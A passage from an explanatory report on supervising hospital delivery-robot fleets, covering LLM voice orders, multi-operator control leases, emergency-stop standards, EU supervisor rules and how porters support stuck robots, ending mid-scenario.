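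Some declines were large. In a scenario that required robots to move cargo in formation, ASI1, one of the nine LLMs, completed every job without the orders and none with them. In the narrow corridor, the scenario most like a hospital lift, the orders helped two LLMs and hurt four, including GPT-4o, whose share of completed jobs fell from 100 to 57 percent. Tran and colleagues' headline reduction of 38 percent in the text the LLM has to read comes from this same scenario, so GPT-4o completed fewer jobs while reading less.

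A more basic problem is that the LLMs without the orders also lacked the information in them. For instance, nobody told them that the room was sealed. The test can therefore show that information sometimes helps a planner, but not that typed orders work better than the same information in an ordinary sentence. Tran and colleagues never compared the two, although the weakness of free text is the main reason they give for the system. They also gave the orders before the first plan of a short simulation, so the test provides little evidence about whether an order still holds after several hours.

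Most of the LLMs were old when the study appeared in October 2026. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all date from 2024. Newer models may handle the orders better, but GPT-6 Astra's record with the obstacle is a reason to test whether they do before relying on them.

### Two people with different orders

Tran and colleagues assume a single supervisor and acknowledge that several supervisors would also need a way to settle conflicts. Open-RMF's lane closures have a similar gap, because they record only whether a lane is open or closed. If the commander closes lift B for the patient and a technician closes it for cleaning, whoever finishes first opens it for both. The fleet manager would have to store two reservations and open the lift only when both had ended.

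One solution is to let only one person at a time give orders to each robot. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) calls this a lease. Everyone has equal rank, and the first person to open a robot's panel, set it a task or steer it gets the lease. The software then blocks orders from anyone else, and shows the robot in green to the holder and in red to everyone else. Once the holder becomes inactive, someone else can take over.

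A test reported in June 2026 involved 36 people in 18 pairs. Each pair shared three simulated wheeled robots and had ten minutes to find ten markers in a building. In one trial, the two people stood in the same room around a single virtual model of the building. In the other, they were in separate rooms, each with their own model, and couldn't talk.

The pairs found about as many markers in the same room (3.9) as apart (4.2), a difference well within chance. Their workload ratings were also almost identical. But they rated their collaboration much higher when they were together (5.3 compared with 4.1) and found it easier to hand over robots. This may be largely because only pairs in the same room could talk to each other.

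The leases prevented conflicting commands to the same robot in every trial. No trial ran without them, so the study can't show how often people would otherwise have given conflicting commands. The leases cover robots but not lifts, so two commanders could each hold the lease on a different robot and send both robots to lift A at the same moment.

When a hold ends also matters. Under Adekoya and colleagues' rule, an open panel counts as activity, so a commander who goes on a break with a robot's panel open may keep everyone else from using it. Open-RMF can reserve an area for one robot at a time, and a robot that staff take out of service keeps its reservation until a person releases it by hand, according to the forum thread *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF*. That makes sense for a broken robot, which is probably still in the area, but a colleague should be able to take over from a commander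 who has left the room.

### Sharing a room or a screen

*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, October 2026) separated the effect of being in the same room from that of seeing the same screen. Eight pairs of operators steered a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear plant, where they had to find a radiation source, shut a valve and rescue a dummy. Each person controlled one robot, and every pair tried all three arrangements.

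| | Same room, shared screen | Separate rooms, shared screen | Same room, separate screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 293 | 352 | 385 |
| Collisions per trial | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay at handovers (seconds) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 58 | 42 |
| Trust rating | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

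Moving the two people into separate rooms raised their workload by half and lowered their trust, even though they could still talk and see the same screen. In the third arrangement, they were back in one room, but each could see only their own robot's camera. Workload and trust returned almost to their original levels, but awareness, handovers and speed did not, and were all worse than when they were apart with a shared screen. Sitting together apparently made the work feel easier, while the shared screen helped people keep track of what was happening.

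The difference in tasks probably explains why separation raised workload here but not in Adekoya and colleagues' study. Adekoya and colleagues' pairs could divide the robots between them and search alone. The task here required both the drone and the ground robot, because only the drone could detect radiation and only the ground robot could turn the valve. The exact figures may not carry over to commanders who rarely steer anything, because this study tested eight pairs, mostly students, who steered the robots by hand.

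Two hospital commanders who each look after their own floors would be more like the searching pairs, and could probably work in separate rooms. But their robots still share the lifts, so both commanders need to see the same list of orders in force, showing who gave each one, why, and when it ends. The list would be just as useful at the seven o'clock morning handover, when the day commander could read "lift B closed to robots since 01:00 for a patient transfer from Ward 4", phone the ward and reopen the lift to robots.

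## What a remote order may do, and how robots are stopped

An order to keep robots out of a lift can safely take effect a minute late, but an order to stop often can't. The commander might say "stop" because a ward has complained about noise, a robot is about to block a doorway, or a camera shows somebody lying on the floor in front of Robot 7. Robots can stop in several ways, only some of which protect people.

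### Pause, controlled stop and emergency stop

When a job is paused, the robot keeps its order and continues once the commander lifts the pause. Depending on the software, the robot may brake at once, or the fleet manager may only stop releasing more of its route. In the second case, the robot could still drive to the far end of the corridor.

In a controlled stop, the robot brakes smoothly and stays where it is. The order to the robot passes through the fleet manager and the wireless network, so it can arrive late or not at all.

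An emergency stop is a safety function, so the manufacturer has to build it to a set level of reliability. On a transport robot, it is usually a red button on the body that anyone nearby can press.

| | Pause | Controlled stop from the screen | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay a job | Halt a robot in the wrong place | Avert danger |
| Path | Fleet manager and wireless network | Fleet manager and wireless network | Button and safety circuit on the robot |
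| Motor power afterwards | On | Usually on | Off |
| Restart | The commander lifts the pause | A new command from the screen | Someone releases the button, then a separate start |
| Protects people | No | Not reliably | Yes, as a backup |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, distinguishes between a normal stop, after which the machine cuts the power to its motors, and an operational stop, which leaves the power on while the machine monitors that it is standing still. It treats the emergency stop as a backup to other protection, not a substitute for it. The regulation exempts driving, which is most of what a transport robot does, from all these rules and sets separate requirements for braking. However, the international standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, has clauses on all three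 kinds of stop. The current edition is ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023). A draft of the next edition, ISO (2026), lists "autonomous mobile robot" among its examples of such trucks.

Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives the three categories from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines:

- **Category 0:** the machine cuts the power immediately.
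- **Category 1:** the machine brakes under control, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2:** the machine brakes under control and keeps the power on.

wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a maker of industrial sensors, allows categories 0 and 1 for stopping in the event of danger but rules out category 2. A motor that still has power could move again if its controller failed. For a robot carrying blood samples, category 1 is presumably better than category 0, because controlled braking is less likely to throw the load about. A pause is normally a category 2 stop, which is convenient because the robot can drive off again at once.

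### Why a spoken "stop" is not an emergency stop

If the commander sees the person on the floor and shouts, "Robot 7, stop!", the robot may well stop, but the shout doesn't meet ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. The 2015 edition, *Safety of machinery*, defines an emergency stop device as "manually actuated", which excludes a microphone.

A spoken "stop" may not meet the standard's other requirements. A single human action has to trigger the stop, but a spoken order may need a button press, a sentence and perhaps a read-back. The stop has to be available at all times, but the commander may be on the phone or the speech software may be restarting. The stop must also stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and start commands must not work before then. If the software treats a spoken "stop" as an ordinary order, the fleet manager's next order could set Robot 7 moving again.

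ISO also requires that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the button. A commander stopping a robot by voice has to think at least about which robot to name, and a misheard number would stop the wrong one.

Speech would also have trouble meeting the reliability required of an emergency stop. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a maker of emergency stop buttons, gives the minimum as "performance level c" on a scale from a to e. Level c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. If a spoken "stop" worked 999 times out of 1,000 and the commander needed it once per eight-hour shift, it would fail 125 times per million hours, more than forty times the limit. The comparison is rough, because the standard covers failures of the safety equipment and not misheard words, but speech recognition would have to be extraordinarily reliable to come close.

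An emergency stop can be wireless if it meets the relevant standards, according to Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops*. One of these standards is IEC 62745, which distinguishes an emergency stop from a general safe stop and from an automatic stop (IEC, 2017). The usual difficulty, as Hoist Magazine points out for cranes, is that a cableless controller often can't guarantee that the stop is always available.

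According to *Cableless control of machinery* (Bastiaans, van Leeuwen and Nagtegaal, 2024), a machine under wireless control should stop automatically if it receives no valid signal for a period set in the risk assessment, normally no more than half a second. It must not restart just because the signal returns. An ordinary phone or tablet may order a controlled stop, but it needs extra hardware to serve as an emergency stop, and the machine must always have a fixed emergency stop too. The guide excludes autonomous machines, so it applies to a transport robot only by analogy, or when someone steers the robot by remote control.

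A hospital could in principle give its commander a certified wireless emergency button on this model. But every robot would then have to stop whenever it lost the signal for half a second, and a robot entering a metal lift car might stop halfway through the door. A porter would also sometimes still have to go to the robot to reset it. If the person who pressed a wireless emergency stop can't see the whole area it controls, ISO 13850 requires an additional reset device on or near the machine, so that someone checks there that the danger has passed.

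The hospital would also have to decide which robots the button stops. By default, an emergency stop covers the whole machine, but IDEC quotes an exception for cases where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards. Stopping all 12 robots at once could leave one in a fire doorway. If each robot had its own button, the commander would have to find the right one among 12.

### How far a robot travels before it stops

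Pericu and colleagues' fixed voice commands took effect in well under two seconds, so 2 seconds is a cautious figure for a short command. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, the robot travels 1.5 × 2 = 3 metres before it even starts to brake. The full stopping distance is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

If the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second, braking adds about 1.1 metres. Onboard safety scanners typically react in about a tenth of a second, and the table includes another tenth for the robot's controller. For a command that goes through an LLM, the table also includes the four seconds that Li and colleagues' system sometimes needed to interpret an instruction.

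| | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard scanner | 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 1.4 m |
| Fixed voice command | 2 s | 3.0 m | 4.1 m |
| Voice command through an LLM | 6 s | 9.0 m | 10.1 m |

If somebody is lying 3 metres ahead, the scanner stops the robot with 1.6 metres to spare. With only a fixed voice command, the robot reaches the person just as it begins to brake. These figures leave out the video delay and the time the commander needs to notice the danger.

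Standards therefore assign this task to the robot. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), the truck must stop before any rigid part of the truck or its load touches a stationary person. The systems that detect people and control the brakes must both reach performance level d, one level above the minimum for an emergency stop. The previous European standard required only a signal that would enable the truck to stop, so manufacturers now have to prove that the scanner and brakes work together.

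The scanner has limits too. According to TÜV Rheinland, the standard doesn't cover people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path. If a nurse steps out of a doorway 1 metre ahead, a robot that needs 1.4 metres to stop will not stop in time. At half the speed it needs only about 0.4 metres, so a speed limit near doorways protects people far better than relying on a commander to shout a stop order.

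In some places the robot has to switch off, or "mute", its detection of people, for example because it must get close to a fixed object. TÜV Rheinland reproduces one case from the standard in which there is more than half a metre of clearance on both sides. The muted robot may then travel at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and the site must mark the floor or provide extra warnings. Even at that speed, the robot would travel another 60 centimetres before a spoken "stop" took effect.

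### The supervisor in EU law

The old EU machinery directive assumed that a moving machine had a driver or operator. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces it on 20 January 2027, introduces a "supervisor" for autonomous mobile machinery. It defines such machinery as mobile machines with a mode in which they ensure all their essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. A hospital transport robot appears to fit this definition, and the commander would be its supervisor.

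The rules are addressed to manufacturers and concern the "supervisory function", meaning the device through which the supervisor receives information and alerts and gives limited orders. The main requirements in Annex III are:

- The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- It may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.
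- The information must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.
- The machine must perform its safety functions itself, even while it is carrying out a remote order.

The regulation also requires autonomous machines to work inside a protected enclosure, to detect people and obstacles, or both. A hospital can't fence off its corridors, so its robots need detection. So if Robot 7's scanner fails, the commander is not allowed to tell it to drive on carefully, even if the corridor looks clear on camera.

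It is unclear what counts as seeing "indirectly". A live camera view of the corridor probably does. A floor map with a moving arrow is more doubtful, especially if the position may be 30 seconds old and the map doesn't show a person on the floor. On a strict reading, a commander without a camera view would not be allowed to restart a robot at all. Yet the regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself after a stop, provided this creates no danger. So if a nurse moves the bed, Robot 7 might be allowed to restart by itself even though the commander isn't allowed to restart it.

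The sentence about seeing applies to stopping as well as starting, so taken literally it would prevent the commander from stopping a robot whose camera had failed. The drafters can hardly have intended this. Elsewhere, the regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls and exempts stop controls from its rule that only one control position may be in use at a time. If a hospital uses leases like those in Adekoya and colleagues' system, it would therefore make sense to let anyone stop a robot, whoever holds its lease.

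The requirement for an active supervisory function may conflict with VDA's rules when a robot loses its connection. The robot can't send alerts or receive orders, so the function is arguably inactive for that robot, but under VDA's rules it continues to the last released point. The fleet manager could reconcile the two by releasing only short stretches, each ending where a robot can safely stand. Bastiaans and colleagues quote a note in IEC 60204-1 that a machine may need to reach a predetermined state before an automatic stop, if stopping immediately would create a hazard. It is an open question whether a regulator would accept this as grounds for a robot to drive another 20 metres.

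The function can also be active when nobody is looking at the screen. The regulation describes the supervision as "non permanent", so the robots presumably don't have to stop whenever the commander looks away. It even tells manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. But it doesn't specify how long the chair may stay empty. (Whether people can notice what the law expects them to notice is a separate problem.)

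### Is a new destination a supervisory order?

The commander's order to take the blood samples to the lab first is not on the list of permitted actions. It isn't a stop, and a laboratory is not a "safe position" in any ordinary sense. If every order from the commander's screen is supervisory, the manufacturer can't offer this one, whether spoken or tapped.

The regulation's wording gives some support to this strict reading, because it defines the supervisory function by its "limited orders" and then applies the word "only" to the list. A new destination also makes a standing robot start moving, so the limits would mean little if the commander could avoid them by calling every order a job.

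The regulation can also be read as treating job assignment as part of the machine's normal operation. Fleet management software sends robots new destinations all night without any person involved, and nothing in the regulation forbids this. It would be strange if the software could send Robot 7 to the lab but a person could not ask it to do so. The regulation also requires autonomous machines to stay within their defined task and movement space, which makes sense only if someone can define their tasks.

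The second reading seems more convincing, as long as the robot's protection doesn't depend on the commander's judgement. If the commander changes the destination to another place on the robot's approved map, the fleet manager plans the route and the scanner works as usual. But if the commander orders the robot to squeeze past the bed, or to drive on after it has lost its position, the commander is judging whether it is safe to move, and the limits on supervisory orders should apply. A manufacturer could separate the two kinds of order on the screen, with new jobs in one panel and the remote start, stop and move-to-safety controls in another, next to the camera view.

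The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation, and the guide may address this. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission has released four chapters, which cover cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration, and overhead power lines. The Commission had not yet finished its notes on autonomous mobile machines, although it planned to publish the whole guide before the end of the year.

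The guide will not be binding. At a meeting of the Machinery Expert Group (2025), the Commission confirmed that the guide would clarify the regulation through examples and best practices without going beyond it. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, describes "the possibility to have a supervisor", which makes the role sound optional. The regulation requires the supervisory function only "where relevant" and doesn't explain when that is.

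Robots that manufacturers placed on the EU market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale, so the example hospital's 12 robots would probably not have to meet the new rules for supervisors. Adding voice control later could change this if it counted as a "substantial modification". A change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires new guards or other protective measures. A voice system that only sends ordinary jobs to the fleet manager probably wouldn't count.

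### The AI Act and US standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An amendment to the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the January 2027 date or the rules on supervisors.

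*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without dropping them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. Until then, a robot maker has the Machinery Regulation's rules on supervision but no AI-specific rules on human oversight.

Even in 2028, the new requirements will cover only some of the AI in a robot fleet. They will probably cover a camera system that uses machine learning to detect people and brake the robot, because it performs a safety function. An LLM that turns speech into jobs is probably not covered, because the amendment excludes AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, automation or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A misheard destination won't cause a collision if the robot brakes for people regardless of the LLM's output,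 but it could send urgent antibiotics to the wrong ward, and the amendment doesn't make clear whether that counts as endangering health and safety. Even if the LLM isn't classed as high-risk, the Act's general duty on AI literacy would require the hospital to help its commander learn how to use it.

The United States relies mainly on general workplace law and industry standards for these robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The details come from standards such as ANSI B56.5 for driverless industrial vehicles and R15.08 for industrial mobile robots, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. NFPA 79, the US standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, uses the same three stop categories as IEC 60204-1, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. Engineers using either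 standard therefore have to decide whether the robot keeps its power after it stops.

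## Sending staff where robots need them

From the control room, the commander can send Robot 7 to another lift but can't move the bed that blocked its way, put a blood sample in a drawer or wipe the drawer clean afterwards. The hospital has to send someone to do these jobs, and that person usually has other duties.

### What robots leave to people

Every robot delivery needs staff to load it, receive it and do some coordination, and a robot that has carried specimens or instruments also needs cleaning. In their November 2026 simulation, Siwek and Świetlicka assume times for this routine work that average about 5.6 minutes per trip across all goods, excluding the walk to the robot.

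If the example hospital's robots made 200 trips in a night, staff would spend nearly 19 hours on routine support and 48 minutes freeing stuck robots. The four porters have 32 working hours between them, so nurses and laboratory staff would probably have to do much of the loading and receiving. A commander whose screen shows only errors would see very little of the routine work.

A commander should check whether a problem can be fixed from the screen before sending a porter across the building. In Plant Services' *Say goodbye to robot wranglers at your warehouse*, Michael Bearman of Vecna Robotics describes warehouse robots that work without help 95 percent of the time (a vendor's figure) and otherwise alert a remote agent. If a robot can't scan the barcode on a pallet, for example, the agent reads it through the camera and types it in.

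### Which robot to help first

Distance doesn't matter to a remote agent, but a porter on foot gets closer to some robots and further from others with every visit, so going to the nearest one first can be a mistake. Suppose one robot is stuck two minutes' walk to the west and two more are stuck side by side three minutes to the east. Ignoring the time it takes to free each robot, a porter who starts with the nearest reaches them after two, seven and seven minutes, a total wait of 16 minutes. Starting in the east gives three, three and eight minutes, or 14 in total.

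Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, plan the whole round instead of one visit at a time. They give each possible round a value:

value of a round = Σ e^(−λt) × value of each rescue − Σ e^(−λt) × μ × time for each walk

The value of a rescue is the extra distance the robot can expect to travel if helped. Rescues and walks count for less the later they happen, and λ sets how quickly their weight falls with time t. The factor μ sets the penalty for each minute of walking. When μ is zero, the best round includes every stuck robot, but when μ is large, the best round may leave some out.

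Robots keep moving and getting stuck during the round, so an exact solution is impractical. Ji and colleagues instead calculate the best round as if nothing would change, and recalculate it as the situation changes. On a simulated farm where robots got stuck between crop rows, this method finished the work sooner than simpler methods and took less of the supervisor's time.

A hospital would have to change both halves of the formula. Distance is a poor measure of value, because a linen robot may have further to go than one carrying a blood sample. The farm supervisor rests between rescues, but a porter has other jobs, so the penalty for a visit should include the delay to the job the porter leaves. A porter about to collect linen can put it off for ten minutes, but one pushing a patient can't leave, even if the stuck robot is nearby.

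*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) covers several helpers but treats them as identical. That assumption makes sense for people at screens but not for porters on different floors. Neither method allows for the porter taking the item out of the robot and carrying it.

### Robot or porter?

Siwek and Świetlicka ask who should be assigned to carry an item when the request first arrives. They replayed 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg, recorded on 92 days, an average of 360 a day. For each request, a program chose between a porter and one of two robots. Between 8 and 30 porters were on duty, depending on the shift, and walked a third faster than the robots drove.

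The simulation compared three ways of supporting the robots. Either porters did all the work, a worker stationed at each of 95 locations did it, or the stationed workers received the goods and porters did the rest. Other duties made staff unavailable 0, 40 or 80 percent of the time. The program received staff locations either immediately or after a ten-minute delay. Combining these variations gave 18 conditions.

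The main rule works by forecasting. When a request arrives, the program considers giving it to a porter and to each idle robot. For each option, it predicts how the whole queue would play out, including the time that staff would spend on loading, receiving and cleaning. It then calculates

L = Σ w × max(0, C − d)

where C is the predicted completion time of a job, d is its deadline and w is its weight. Specimens have a weight of 4 and everything else has a weight of 1. A specimen that arrives five minutes late adds 20 to L, and one that arrives early adds nothing. The program chooses the option with the lowest L. If options tie, it takes the one with the shortest total time from request to delivery across the queue, and if they still tie, it chooses a porter. Since porters are faster, a robot gets a job mainly when the program expects this to reduce lateness somewhere in the queue.

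### Choosing better missions or fewer

Siwek and Świetlicka compared this rule with the same forecast without the staff support. Counting the support reduced average weighted lateness by 13 percent, from 1.244 to 1.081 minutes per request, but it also reduced robot missions from 6.6 to 2.6 a day. If robots are on average worse than porters, using them less would reduce lateness even if the program picked their missions at random.

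To separate the two effects, they added a rule that randomly assigned requests to idle robots at a rate that produced about the same number of missions. They also limited the forecast without support to that number, keeping only its highest-rated missions.

| | Missions a day | Calls to staff a day | Missions started with no idle porter | Weighted lateness (minutes per request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
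| Porters only | 0 | 0 | – | 0.968 |
| Forecast with support | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 1.081 |
| Forecast with support, only if staff are idle | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 0.994 |
| Random choice | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 1.121 |
| Forecast without support | 6.6 | 16.5 | 27% | 1.244 |
| Forecast without support, restricted | 2.6 | 6.8 | 59% | 1.170 |

After correcting for small differences in the number of missions, the forecast with support did better than random choice by only 0.026 minutes, which could be chance. By this comparison, nearly all the benefit of counting support came from sending fewer robots.

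With the same number of missions, the restricted forecast was 0.090 minutes worse than the forecast with support, and also worse than random choice. More than half of the original improvement therefore came from choosing better missions. When porters did all the support, 95 percent of the missions the restricted forecast chose carried specimens, and 96 percent of its missions arrived late. It assigned urgent samples to robots because the porters were busy, but the robots then had to wait for the same porters to load them.

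Even under the forecast with support, missions often required help from busy people. Where porters did some or all of the support, 46 percent of its missions started when no porter was idle, compared with 18 percent under random choice. The forecast is meant to reduce predicted lateness, and a robot does this mostly when the queue is long, which is usually when everyone is occupied.

With a simple extra condition, the program sent a robot only if one idle worker could load it and another could receive the goods. This almost halved the calls to staff and reduced the time robots spent waiting for people from 36 to 15.5 minutes a day. Lateness also fell, mostly because the program sent fewer robots. However, the robots saved less staff time, 6.5 minutes a day instead of 11.9.

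Counting only the minutes saved can overstate how much the robots help porters. When porters did all the support, the forecast with support saved 4.7 minutes of staff time a day, but the porters missed as much of their other work as they did without robots, because the calls came when they had other duties.

### When the robots helped

Porters working without robots had the lowest average lateness. Their advantage over the forecast with support came from the conditions in which staff were unavailable 80 percent of the time. In the other conditions there was no detectable difference, but the robots carried fewer than one request in a hundred, so they could hardly have affected average lateness.

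Robots clearly reduced lateness in one set of conditions, with workers stationed at every location, staff unavailable 40 percent of the time and demand 10 or 20 percent above normal. The forecast with support then reduced lateness by 0.18 and 0.40 minutes per request, respectively, compared with porters alone. But stationing 95 workers round the clock adds 2,280 staff hours a day, while the porters work 496. When Siwek and Świetlicka kept the total at 496 by replacing some porters with three or six stationed workers, the robots never did as well as the full team of porters.

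Letting the robot leave its goods in a box at the destination halved its disadvantage. The disadvantage grew with more robots, faster robots or fewer porters. It also grew when robots carried several loads per tour, because each load still had to be loaded and received separately. In the scenario closest to the example hospital, where robots worked only at night alongside four porters, deliveries were slightly later than with the porters alone.

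A hospital may accept some lateness to save more staff time. One version of the rule let a robot take a job if doing so saved staff time, made no delivery miss its deadline by more than was forecast with a porter, and added no more than ten minutes to the queue's total delivery time. Under this version, robots made 30 missions a day and saved 134 staff minutes, but average lateness was 47 percent higher than with porters alone.

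The Freiburg records contain the times and places of the requests but not the goods, deadlines or staffing, which are assumed. Halving the share of urgent specimens did not change the comparison between the two forecasts at equal numbers. A more serious weakness is that every simulated worker answers every call and loses only the minutes the interruption takes. The workers also become unavailable in regular half-hour cycles, whereas an emergency on a real ward can take several people away at once. Siwek and Świetlicka expect such simultaneous absences to make support more expensive. They also devised the idle-staff condition after seeing the other results, so it needs to be tested on another hospital's requests.

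### Sending robots when everyone is busy

A month earlier, in October 2026, Siwek and Świetlicka had tested another rule on the same Freiburg requests. It sent a robot only if every porter was busy and the robot was predicted to finish the trip by the deadline. For routine goods, the rule added further conditions, such as keeping one robot in reserve.

With two robots, the share of late deliveries rose from 6.60 to 6.98 percent overall and from 3.79 to 4.62 percent among urgent deliveries. With four robots, these shares rose to 7.42 and 5.44 percent. The requirement that every porter be busy probably explains part of the poor result, as it is the opposite of the idle-staff condition that worked in November.

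The robots also broke up the porters' free time. Two robots needed 56 minutes of support a day per 100 beds, and the porters' free periods of at least ten minutes shrank by a total of 11.5 minutes. A two-minute call in the middle of a 20-minute gap leaves two nine-minute gaps, which may each be too short for another job.

The figures depend heavily on the model. In one scenario of the same study, counting the porters' walks between jobs raised lateness from 5 to 55 percent, even without robots. The finding that robots brought no stable improvement held across most scenarios, but a hospital's own rate of late deliveries is unlikely to match these percentages.

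### Fixed responsibilities or a shared pool

A hospital with several porters can assign each one certain robots or floors, or let whoever is free answer the next call. Suppose two porters each get three calls an hour and a call takes ten minutes on average, with random timing as in the commander's queue. If each answers only their own calls, a robot waits ten minutes on average for a porter to become free. If they share the calls, it waits 3.3 minutes, because no robot waits for one porter while the other is idle.

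Sharing can also make porters walk farther. If every call takes two extra minutes of walking, the average delay, including that walk, rises to 8.8 minutes. With three extra minutes it reaches 12.5, which is longer than when the calls are kept separate. The delay grows by more than the added walking time because a porter who is walking can't answer the next call. A shared pool therefore suits people at screens better than porters in a large building.

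Experiments with people at screens have found smaller differences than the queueing calculation suggests. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), Gao, Cummings and Solovey had each of 24 pairs use 24 robots to search a simulated disaster site for victims. In half the pairs, each person controlled 12 robots, while the other pairs shared control of all 24. The two groups found and missed similar numbers of victims and made similar numbers of errors.

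Sharing did make the work feel easier, especially for the more heavily loaded person in each pair. The pairs who shared also talked more, averaging 178 seconds per session compared with 53. Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors, though this doesn't show that talking prevented them.

Gao and colleagues then built a simulation that reproduced these results, and varied the operators and the workload. When one operator was much slower, that operator was busy about three times as long as the other if each had fixed robots, but only about one and a half times as long if they shared a pool. Sharing also helped when one half of the robots produced most of the work. When work arrived evenly, sharing helped little, and if one operator also slacked off, fixed robots could divide the work more fairly.

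In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams* (2010), Wang, Lewis and Chien let 30 pairs of people decide how to share control of 24 robots. Pairs who controlled all the robots jointly found more victims than pairs who divided them up, but also missed more. The comparison is not quite fair, because eight of the 11 joint pairs had robots that planned their own routes, compared with three of the 12 pairs who split them. These robots covered more ground, so people using them both found and missed more victims, however they organised themselves. Joint pairs still seemed to have some advantage in victims found per area searched, a measure that allows for the extra ground.

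Vecna's remote agents work from a shared queue and claim each alert before dealing with it, which should keep two people from answering the same one. The hospital's porters could each look after their own floors and take calls from elsewhere when a robot has waited too long. Some of the pairs in Gao and colleagues' study did something similar without being told to, dividing the shared robots by number or location but changing the plan as the work required.

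### What happened on real wards

Hospitals that have tried delivery robots have found much the same problem with staff time that appeared in the simulations. ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse-led Innovation* (2025) describes three robots that made more than 48,600 deliveries at a US hospital in just over three years. Each robot had a full-time attendant at first, but later one attendant looked after all three during the day.

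Deliveries with an attendant were about five minutes faster, mainly because the attendants prevented very long delays. The robots averaged one and a half deliveries per hour of operation. At that rate, an attendant who looks after one robot spends about 40 minutes of working time on each delivery, so the five minutes are expensive. (The attendants also trained staff and solved technical problems, which this estimate ignores.)

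The hospital had bought the robots to relieve nurses, but nurses received far more deliveries than they sent, partly because using a robot made an informal errand formal. A nurse who needs a bag of fluid can walk to the next unit and borrow one in three minutes. To get it by robot, the nurse phones a colleague there, who stops work, calls the robot, waits for it and loads it. ChristianaCare estimates this could take 15 minutes. The hospital kept two robots, mostly for equipment and pharmacy runs.

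*Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* (Proof News, 2026) reports that, according to nurses at MultiCare hospitals in Washington state, a robot called Moxi got lost and eventually needed a handler. The nurses stopped trusting it with blood samples because a late sample would be useless and they would have to draw another. Two of the hospitals gave up their robots in 2024 and 2025. The article relies on a few nurses, and Moxi's maker says these early deployments helped it improve the robot's use of lifts. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals about Moxi; five confirmed they were still using it and the others did not reply.

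Nurses in *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* made a similar distinction, accepting slow delivery of ordinary items but showing more caution about medication.

A robot that saves time in one department can add work in another. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a review, describes a pharmacy robot that cut the average time from receiving an order to sending it out by 30 percent and saved an estimated $14,100 a year. Pharmacy technicians no longer had to make the deliveries, but nurses had to take over the technicians' task of sorting and storing the medicines. The nurses found the robot reliable but disliked the extra work.

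Nurses were also interrupted often already. Hong and Lee (2025), in *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses*, observed 11 nurses in South Korea and counted between nine and eleven interruptions an hour, including multitasking. If the example hospital's 200 nightly trips went to ten wards, each ward would receive a robot about every 24 minutes. That might be tolerable if the nurses took turns, but much less so if the robots always called the same one.

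Robots seem to fit in best where someone is already there to handle them. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a delivery robot that some hospital units welcomed and others resented. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, writes that the robot was popular in the post-natal unit, which had fewer emergencies and a staff member always available to load the linen.

Batching deliveries also helps if staff can prepare the batch together. In *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, pharmacy staff pack infusions by ward and load them into a robot that can serve four departments in one trip. The unsuccessful tours in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation collected separate requests, so each request still took up someone's time at pickup and delivery.

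### Two stuck robots and one free porter

At half past three, two of the example hospital's robots are stuck. Robot 7 is carrying a blood sample that must reach the lab within 15 minutes, and Robot 5 is carrying linen that nobody needs for two hours. The only free porter is a one-minute walk from Robot 5 and a four-minute walk from Robot 7. The two robots are a four-minute walk apart.

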